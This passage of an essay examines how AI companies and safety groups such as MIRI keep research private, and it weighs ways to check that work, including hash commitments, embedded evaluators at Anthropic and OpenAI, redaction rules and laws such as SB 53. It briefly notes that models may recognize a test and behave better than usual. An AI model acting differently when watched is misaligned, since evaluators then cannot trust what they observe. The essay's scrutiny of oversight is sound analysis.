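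Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, argued in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that AI is code people write and control, that expecting it to decide to kill anyone is a category error, and that those who fear it offer no testable hypothesis. The complaint about testing is fair, but it applies equally to predictions that nothing will go wrong. The category error objection misses MIRI's argument, which doesn't require an AI system to be alive or to hate anybody, just as a chess program can take the pieces in its way without having feelings about its opponent.

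Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team and later started an AI education company and an investment fund, once compared the fear of evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2023 he suggested that some large companies were encouraging the fear of extinction to avoid competing with freely available models. AI startups like those he backs benefit from such models, so he has a financial interest in the debate too.

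These four people mostly make arguments that anyone can examine, and we shouldn't dismiss those arguments because of their investments any more than we should dismiss MIRI's because of its private research. Their interests matter when they ask us to accept a judgment with little argument, such as that the risk is zero or that an incident was totally preventable.

Proponents have interests too. LeCun points out that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is Dario Amodei's sister and is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky also sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, and Open Philanthropy was MIRI's largest funder. A novice counting how many independent experts are worried ought to know about these ties.

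### Skeptics with less to gain

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who worked together at Princeton University, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world about as much as electricity did, but slowly, because people and institutions take decades to adapt. They think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They have a book and a newsletter to sell, but they don't lose money if governments slow down AI, so their agreement with Huang that extinction isn't imminent is better evidence than another chip maker's would be.

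Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, now works full-time at Inria, a French public research institute. He told the newspaper Libération that superintelligence is "a science-fiction term" and that the debate about it was harming technological development, young people and the outlook of whole countries (Cerf 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). He described the young people who resign from AI companies as naive and often not really engineers, and said that resigning lets them feel virtuous. Like Huang's remarks, this is speculation about motives and not evidence about whether their fears are reasonable, so critics without a commercial stake can also make weak arguments.

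Another disadvantage for skeptics in universities and public institutes is that they can't see what the companies know. Kapoor has tried to change this as one of the eight researchers behind the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades AI companies on how much they disclose. Narayanan sits on its advisory board. So two prominent skeptics have been asking AI companies for much the same disclosure as the people who fear catastrophe.

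### What companies keep from the public

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives a company one point for each of 100 disclosures about how it builds its main AI model, what the model can do, and how people use it. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89% of the time. The thirteen companies averaged about 41 points, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in 2023. This table shows seven of them, with the share of points each earned for disclosures about risks and about computing power.

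| Company | Score | Change from 2024 | Risks | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | higher | 100% | 100% |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | 60% | 0% |
| Google | 41 | −6 | 20% | 11% |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | 60% | 0% |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | 20% | 22% |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 14 | not scored | 0% | 11% |

The fall from 2024 is partly due to a harder test. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 questions, made others stricter and kept only nine unchanged. But companies also became less cooperative. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025. Anthropic did not submit one, so the researchers compiled it themselves. Nvidia declined to take part and has no score.

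Anthropic and OpenAI, which warn about AI, tell the public more about risks than Google, Meta or xAI do, but neither earned a point for disclosing the computing power behind its models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, did better by disclosing how it divided computing power among the teams that built and released its model. Anthropic dropped from METR's assessment a related question about how much of its computing power goes to safety. DeepSeek's disclosure doesn't show how much it devotes to safety, but it suggests that a company can publish something about its allocation and stay in business.

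Wan and colleagues conclude from the wide range of scores that transparency is mostly a matter of choice. IBM's example only partly supports this, because IBM told them its model cost about $10 million to build, and leading companies have more expensive secrets to protect. By outside estimates, the models that use the most computing power are the ones whose developers disclose the least about it. A high score also doesn't mean that a company's models are safe, since the index gives credit for disclosing both good and bad results.

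#### Papers that wait

Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI later built ChatGPT on it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the aim was to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher couldn't imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now, according to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

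A group that feared an AI race might delay papers in the same way. But Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the scientists also said DeepMind had held back work that made Google's own models look weaker, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Learning that Google's models were worse than people thought wouldn't help rivals build better ones, so Google more likely hid that work to avoid embarrassment. It may have withheld the work on OpenAI's weaknesses because it could help attackers, or to avoid a quarrel.

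Google was also late with safety information. In spring 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its leading model, without a model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests. Google had done the testing and promised a report on 2 April, but hadn't published one a week later, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments, Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. OpenAI, which warns more loudly about AI risk, had also published the safety report for its Deep Research model weeks late that year.

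Meta used to be the best-known defender of openness. It let anyone download the weights of its Llama models, and in 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models were safer than closed ones. A year later, while LeCun was still his chief AI scientist, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Meta published the weights of Llama 4 but no technical report on it, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Meta had made light of the danger, but it now gave the same reason as the proponents for releasing less, and outsiders can't tell how much of its caution was commercial.

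Outsiders can't learn everything about a model from its published weights either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examines sixteen notable open releases and finds that none came with the full recipe for its training data. Critics can run these models but can't work out what data the developers trained them on.

#### Findings of harm

OpenAI has reportedly become reluctant to publish research on how AI might damage the economy, for instance by replacing workers. Four people told Wired this anonymously and said it had contributed to at least two members of the economic research team leaving. OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that Tom Cunningham, one of those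 who left, wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm". He now works at METR (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI in a Bad Light*). If the account is right, both skeptics and proponents have been arguing about jobs without some of the relevant evidence.

Better evidence exists about Facebook, now Meta, because an employee leaked its internal documents. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal published parts of the company's research on Instagram, including a slide that read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook replied that this figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that many teenagers said Instagram helped them. It then released some of the slides with its own comments. The company may have had a point about the figure, but parents and scientists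 could discuss it only after the leak. The case doesn't concern extinction, but it shows that a company may hold evidence of harm to its customers while the public argues without seeing it.

### Whose secrecy is worse?

Commercial firms and groups that warn of catastrophe hide different things, for different reasons, and the cost of their mistakes falls on different people.

| | Reason for secrecy | What the public can't see | Who has checked | Who loses if the judgment is wrong |
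|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Fear of speeding up AI | Most of its technical research | Nobody whom MIRI has named | People who would have benefited from AI, if a halt was unnecessary |
| Anthropic | The same fear, and commercial advantage | Training methods and much of the evidence of acceleration | METR | Everyone, if its models are more dangerous than it thinks |
| Google DeepMind | Commercial advantage | Some papers, for months or permanently | Its own reviewers, and METR for some models | Everyone, if its models are more dangerous than it thinks |
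| Skeptics such as Huang and LeCun | Commercial advantage | Their companies' plans, which their doubts rarely depend on | Anyone who reads their arguments | Everyone, if the danger is real |

An organization's motives don't determine whether its claims are true, but self-interest affects which findings get out. A company that publishes only its successful safety tests misleads people, as drug companies have done by withholding unfavorable trials. A group that hides nearly everything and publishes a few results regardless of how they turned out will teach readers little, but it won't systematically mislead them. MIRI's blanket secrecy rule was closer to this, and its leaders admitted that their main project had failed. DeepMind sometimes published selectively, if its scientists are right.

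People who think MIRI's secrecy is worse than a company's point out that the institute is asking for a worldwide halt, which would delay new medicines, cost a great deal of money, and require governments to enforce it against unwilling countries. They argue that anyone who proposes this should show their evidence, whereas a company that wants to carry on as before seems to be asking for nothing.

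I think that last part is wrong: carrying on is also a choice, and if the danger is real it exposes everyone to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a halt would cost the world 1 unit and a catastrophe 100, and that a halt would remove the risk entirely. Halting is then worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe, p, satisfies

100p > 1

or in other words if p is above 1%. A proponent has to show only that the chance is higher than that, while a skeptic has to show that it is lower, which usually takes more evidence. If a halt would cost 20 units, as someone with Andreessen's hopes for AI might say, the chance would have to be above 20%, and the proponent would have much more to prove.

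How much MIRI's private failure matters depends on these assumptions. If a catastrophe is likely when alignment is hard, the chance of catastrophe is far above 1% whether the probability that alignment is hard is 55% or 77%. The difference matters more to someone choosing between a halt and a cheaper policy, such as spending more on alignment research, which makes sense only if the problem is manageable. A legislator making that choice has good reason to ask MIRI what happened in its programme.

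MIRI's secrecy weakens one part of its case, but its general warning does not depend on the private research. A company that tells the public its models are safe enough to sell usually relies much more on hidden evidence, because nobody else has tested the models as thoroughly or knows how they were trained. Commercial secrecy does more harm by this comparison, though skeptics who work in industry mostly do not rely on hidden evidence when they argue in public.

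Anthropic and OpenAI are open to both complaints because they warn of disaster and also sell the technology. The legal speed limit Amodei has proposed would be costly for other companies as well as Anthropic, and might benefit a company that is already ahead. The evidence Anthropic kept out of METR's assessment is relevant both to whether such a law is urgent and to whether Anthropic can safely continue without one.

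## Ways to check private work without publishing it

Anthropic could let more people examine that evidence without publishing it, and MIRI could do the same with its old research. The methods differ in what they can check, what outsiders still have to take on trust, who bears the cost, and who can stop the findings from coming out. If an organization can quietly cancel a check, outsiders who hear nothing won't know whether the check found nothing or never happened.

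### Trusted readers

Larks, who reviewed AI safety charities for donors, hoped that the largest donors would read MIRI's secret research and vouch for it to smaller ones. A competent reader can check whether the research exists, is any good, and is as dangerous as the organization believes. Everyone else has to trust the reader's judgment and trust that the organization showed the reader everything relevant. Reviewing the work takes the reader time, and the organization decides whom to invite.

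The choice of outside reader affects how informative a verdict on private research is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group's research has a 50% chance of being good. A friendly reader would approve good work 95% of the time and poor work 60% of the time, while a skeptical reader would approve good work 60% of the time and poor work 10% of the time. Approval from the friendly reader raises the chance that the work is good to only 61% (0.475 / 0.775), while approval from the skeptic raises it to 86% (0.30 / 0.35). An organization confident in its research should therefore want the skeptic. It should also agree beforehand that the reader will publish the verdict either way, since otherwise only favorable verdicts will appear.

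Donors who read a group's private research and then give more are at least backing their opinion with money. But a donor who has funded the group for years may find it hard to admit that its work is poor, so their judgment is closer to a friend's than a skeptic's.

When Byrne asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report, he was proposing his committee as a trusted reader. Its members have very different interests from Anthropic's, which is an advantage, but most are novices who would need a technical adviser to interpret the data.

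Every extra reader is another person who might leak. Conjecture calculates that six readers who are each 99% reliable would together keep a secret 94% of the time (0.99^6). Outside bodies are also targets for theft. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key to its account for using public AI models and run up a large bill. In May it saw attackers systematically probing its systems, including a failed attempt to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards. Within METR, only the researchers directly involved learn about a company's unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename.

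### Delayed release

An organization could promise to publish everything after a fixed term, such as five years. Outsiders could eventually check the work itself, but until then they would have only the promise to go on. Researchers elsewhere would duplicate work during the delay.

The mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin sent the Academy of Sciences in Paris a sealed envelope in 1940, while serving in the French army, and died a few months later. The academy opened it in 2000 and found that he had anticipated part of a theory of random processes that Kiyosi Itô had since worked out independently. The envelope proved that Doeblin had the ideas first, but nobody else could use them while it was sealed.

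How long research should stay private depends on the hazard. A fixed term doesn't work for a weapon recipe, which doesn't become safe with age. Soares set no date for releasing MIRI's research, but a five-year term would have made the programme that began in 2017 public between 2022 and 2025.

The organization can still break its promise to publish on a set date. It could make that harder by giving an archive a copy to publish on that date, and by requiring an outsider's consent to any extension. The work could then also leak from the archive. Even without an archive, a fixed term improves on MIRI's rule because the organization would have to announce an extension, and people could ask why.

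### Predictions under seal

In 1676 the English scientist Robert Hooke published a jumble of letters, "ceiiinosssttuv". Two years later he revealed that they spelled *ut tensio, sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force"), his law of springs. Hooke could prove that he'd had the idea by 1676, and nobody had been able to use it in the meantime.

Computers do this better with a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters. The fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, so capitalizing one letter gives a very different fingerprint. Anyone can quickly compute a text's fingerprint, but nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown text from its fingerprint or to find two texts with the same one.

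Suppose a group finds in January 2027 that a popular safety method fails on large models, and fears that saying so would help somebody. It could commit itself to the finding like this:

1. It writes down the sentence "Method A fails on models with more than 50 billion parameters."
2. It adds a random string of 32 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f.
3. It computes the fingerprint of the sentence and string together, and posts it publicly with the date.
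4. In 2029 it publishes the sentence and the string. Anyone can compute the fingerprint again and see that it matches.

Without the random string, a rival could list a thousand likely sentences, compute their fingerprints and look for a match. The string has 16^32 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38, and a computer trying a trillion per second would need about 10^19 years to get through them all.

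Posting a fingerprint of a sentence and revealing the sentence later proves that a group had that exact sentence by the posting date. It doesn't prove that the sentence is true, and it can mislead if the group chooses what to reveal. A group could post fingerprints of both "Method A fails" and "Method A works", then reveal only the one that turned out to be right. Or it could post fingerprints of twenty yes-or-no guesses, of which about ten would come true by luck, and reveal only those. It can rule this out by putting all its predictions in one file, posting a single fingerprint and promising to reveal the whole file on a set date. Readers would then see the wrong predictions too, and if the group never revealed the file, they could draw their own conclusions.

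The procedure takes a few minutes and costs almost nothing, and nobody outside the group can block it. If MIRI had posted a fingerprint of its notes on the tiling problem in 2018, donors could tell whether a paper published now matched the solution Soares had announced. MIRI could also post fingerprints of its staff's estimates of how likely each project is to work. Anthropic could publish the fingerprint of METR's unredacted report, so that a court or committee obtaining the report years later would know that nobody had altered it.

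### Accounts of projects and hours

The reader who questioned MIRI's fundraiser in 2025 wanted a simpler disclosure, a list of projects with the hours spent on each and what came of them. For example, an institute could report, without helping anyone build anything dangerous, that it ran six secret projects in a year, spent 9,000 hours on them, and abandoned two because an experiment failed and one because the researcher left.

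An organization could publish yearly figures on its private research, such as the number of projects and the hours spent on them. Outsiders would have to take almost all of this on trust, but it would still tell them more than a claim of "steady progress". An accountant who knew nothing about AI could check the hours against the payroll. Giving donors a false figure is also riskier for an institute than vague optimism, because someone may later show that the figure was wrong. Conjecture would object, because it thinks its own staff should ideally not know how many secret projects exist. It could instead publish a total for all its research, with the share of projects that failed. Writing this would take a manager a day or two each year, and the organization would not need anyone else's permission.

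### Evaluators inside the company

These methods all suit small research groups better than they suit companies. A company's claims are mostly about AI systems that change from month to month, so somebody has to look at the systems themselves. OpenAI has let outside testers try early versions of its models before release since GPT-4. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing at that stage comes too late. The problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so tests on a finished model couldn't have caught it. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses only internally. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use, which a test of the model can't reveal. Models may also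 recognize a test and behave better than usual.

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with much the same access as employees. Anthropic began with METR in October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), it gave the six staff company equipment and workspace. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that their access to internal tools is roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can only require redactions in narrow categories that it set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and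 information about its models' design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them, Apollo Research and the nonprofit Transluce, which studies how AI models behave, have explained their terms in some detail.

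| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of an employee | Agreed areas of training, testing and internal use | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
| What the company can remove | Material in narrow, preset categories | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
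| Other limits on publication | None announced | Nothing based on talks with staff unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR will also study misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help monitor training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes this but compares it to contract work.

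Transluce's limit on internal models is the most worrying of these terms, because Apollo expects some of the worst risks to appear in those models. If Transluce found alarming behavior in one, it couldn't publish the result, but it would give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce also promises to report publicly which access it asked for and whether OpenAI granted it. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and may screen them for conflicts of interest and security risks.

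Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI has not provided the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI says the assessments meet its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow this pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

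Better terms for reviewers don't necessarily mean fewer redactions. In October METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it, but Anthropic removed nothing. Two weeks later, when it had no such veto, Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from METR's assessment of the company's research speed. The October reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal report, so they had little confidential information to reveal, whereas the November team had spent eleven weeks with the company's data.

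Anthropic had broader power to redact in November than it had announced in October. The terms of METR's assessment, which began in August, let it remove "any non-public information". Outsiders cannot tell whether the narrower categories announced in October would have permitted the same redactions. METR's next assessment under the October terms should make Anthropic's redactions easier to judge, because METR can say whether they kept to the categories.

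### METR's rule on redactions

In October 2026, METR set out its approach to working with AI companies, which it applied at the top of the November assessment. It insists on being free to say whether the company used its right to redact and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on what the company removed. METR had done something similar after its earlier evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, when METR staff member Lucas Sato listed the redacted material, which included details of a checklist of assurances and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. He added that none of it had affected the conclusions.

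Readers could therefore judge the GPT-5 evaluation's argument from its text, while readers of the November assessment knew that much of its argument was missing. Without the rule, the two documents might have looked equally complete.

The rule also gives companies less reason to redact evidence to protect their image. If METR finds something embarrassing and the company removes the evidence, METR can still publish its overall conclusion and tell readers that it rests on hidden material, which would make the company look worse than if it had left the evidence in. This works only if the evaluator has the right to publish its conclusion even when the evidence is removed.

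Readers still have to rely on METR to decide which redactions matter, and it might judge wrongly, particularly when the evidence is ambiguous. They also can't assess the redacted evidence themselves, but they no longer have to guess whether it contains anything worrying. Other evaluators have negotiated similar rights. Transluce can say whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its right to explain its own limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce will also record its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should make it easier to compare evaluators' terms.

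### Who the evaluators depend on

METR is funded mainly by donations. It has taken no money from AI companies, and it refuses donations that employees of the leading ones make or direct. Its supporters include foundations and the British government's AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. But the companies give it "significant free tokens," which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a company cut them off, METR would have to buy tokens or do less work. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI either, though OpenAI covers its computing costs.

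Most companies pay the accountants who audit them, so judged by payments alone, METR and Transluce are more independent than an ordinary auditor. Free tokens are harder for evaluators to avoid, because nobody can test a model without running it. Governments or foundations could pay for the computing, or the companies could pay into a common fund distributed by a neutral body. Evaluators would then have less to lose by criticizing any one company.

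Personal ties are a bigger problem. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that the law holds accountants to a stricter standard, under which an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

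Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic announced METR's terms. Anthropic's promise not to veto METR's reports addresses part of the criticism, but the point about authority still stands. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners, while METR has access only as long as Anthropic allows it. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could tell the public, which would do some harm to Anthropic's reputation, but METR couldn't make Anthropic act on its findings.

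People also move between AI companies and the groups that evaluate them. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team and now works at METR, and Anthropic offered a job to someone on METR's assessment team. People who have worked inside a company know where to look for problems, so banning such moves would leave evaluators less competent. OpenAI's agreements include rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on "cool-off periods", which delay moves between evaluator and company. These rules can reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but they don't address friendships between evaluators and company staff.

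### Insiders who speak out

Employees can reveal what an evaluator never asked to see, unless their employer has made speaking out too expensive. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticize the company. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and the agreement barred signers from admitting that it existed. One researcher who left over safety worries refused to sign, expecting to give up most of his family's wealth.

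Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision allowing it. Piper then published company documents with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI broad powers to take shares back. OpenAI dropped the provision and released most former staff from their promises not to criticize the company. The threat of losing shares could have kept people quiet, even though Altman may have signed the documents without reading them closely and there is no known case of OpenAI enforcing the provision.

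Such agreements also make silence uninformative, much as MIRI's blanket policy did. When a researcher left OpenAI quietly, outsiders couldn't tell whether the researcher had no concerns or was afraid of losing shares. Outsiders knew about MIRI's policy, but OpenAI's agreement was secret, so before May 2024 they couldn't know how little they could infer from a quiet departure.

OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October 2026 is a harder case, because the company had a legitimate interest in enforcing its rules on sensitive information. Companies will share more with evaluators if they can rely on their staff to follow such rules. OpenAI says the three researchers broke them. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. OpenAI faulted Korbak for how he had communicated with METR, and he answered that talking to METR was the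 job.

Both sides could be partly right. Korbak may have broken a rule about how to share information without sharing anything METR shouldn't have had, or the company may have enforced an ordinary rule more strictly against people it found troublesome. An independent reader with access to the messages and the policy could probably tell which account is closer to the truth. METR presumably has its own record of what Korbak told it, though it may have promised to keep that confidential.

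A month later, OpenAI made an agreement with Apollo Research under which Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless Apollo confirms the fact for itself or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumor and gives employees a clearer idea of what will happen to their words. But the public may never learn that an employee fears the company is making a mistake, since nobody can confirm that fear from documents.

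### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report serious safety incidents to a state agency and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

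Companies may redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They have to describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Because trade secrets are a permitted reason, a company doesn't need to claim that a commercial redaction is about safety. But the company writes the explanation, and no independent reviewer has to do what METR does and say whether the missing passage matters.

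SB 53 also protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to a manager who can deal with it. It doesn't cover reports to newspapers or to evaluators such as METR. Other laws may protect an employee who goes to them, but someone in Korbak's position couldn't rely on SB 53.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and keep technical documentation that regulators can request. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and fine companies. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential, so regulators learn more than the public does. Companies that sign the accompanying voluntary code of practice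 agree to publish summaries of their safety reports, without sensitive commercial details, where this is needed to deal with the risk.

METR acknowledged, in a proposal that PulseAugur summarizes, that forced disclosure might lead companies to avoid discovering risks they would have to report. It suggested sharing the most sensitive findings only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. This would also make it easier for a company to tell the truth about a bad result.

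Neither law applies to MIRI, because it doesn't train or sell large models. SB 53 would probably cover even a nonprofit if it trained a large enough model. American tax law requires MIRI to publish its total spending and the pay of its senior staff, but not its research findings. A legislator who wants to know why its programme failed will have to ask MIRI, which can refuse to answer.

### Judging the evaluator

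A novice who couldn't judge Anthropic's claims about its models now has to judge METR's claims about Anthropic. Appointing someone to check METR would only raise the question of who checks that person. Goldman's advice about choosing between experts also applies to evaluators, with the same difficulties. METR and Anthropic share friends, an office building and many ideas, so they may share mistakes that no amount of access would reveal.

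Novices have better evidence about whether an evaluator is honest than about the private research it checks. They can't assess a measurement of algorithmic progress, but they can find out who pays METR, whether Anthropic can veto its reports, whether METR says that redactions mattered, and whether it ever disagrees with the company. Suppose a novice thinks an evaluator is equally likely to be honest or a rubber stamp. If an honest evaluator would publish a serious criticism in a given year with probability 0.6, and a rubber stamp with probability 0.02, a single criticism raises the chance that the evaluator is honest to 97% (0.30 / 0.31). METR has published several, which is strong evidence that it will criticize a company, but not that it understands everything it sees.

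Evaluators can also make their own work easier to check. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. If METR describes a test well enough for someone else to run it on a public model, a rival evaluator can find mistakes in it. Anthropic has hired other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Most of Hugging Face's staff don't come from the small community that founded MIRI and METR, and its own systems have been the target of an AI break-in. If they looked at the same evidence and agreed with METR, a novice would learn more from that than from the agreement of another evaluator in Berkeley.
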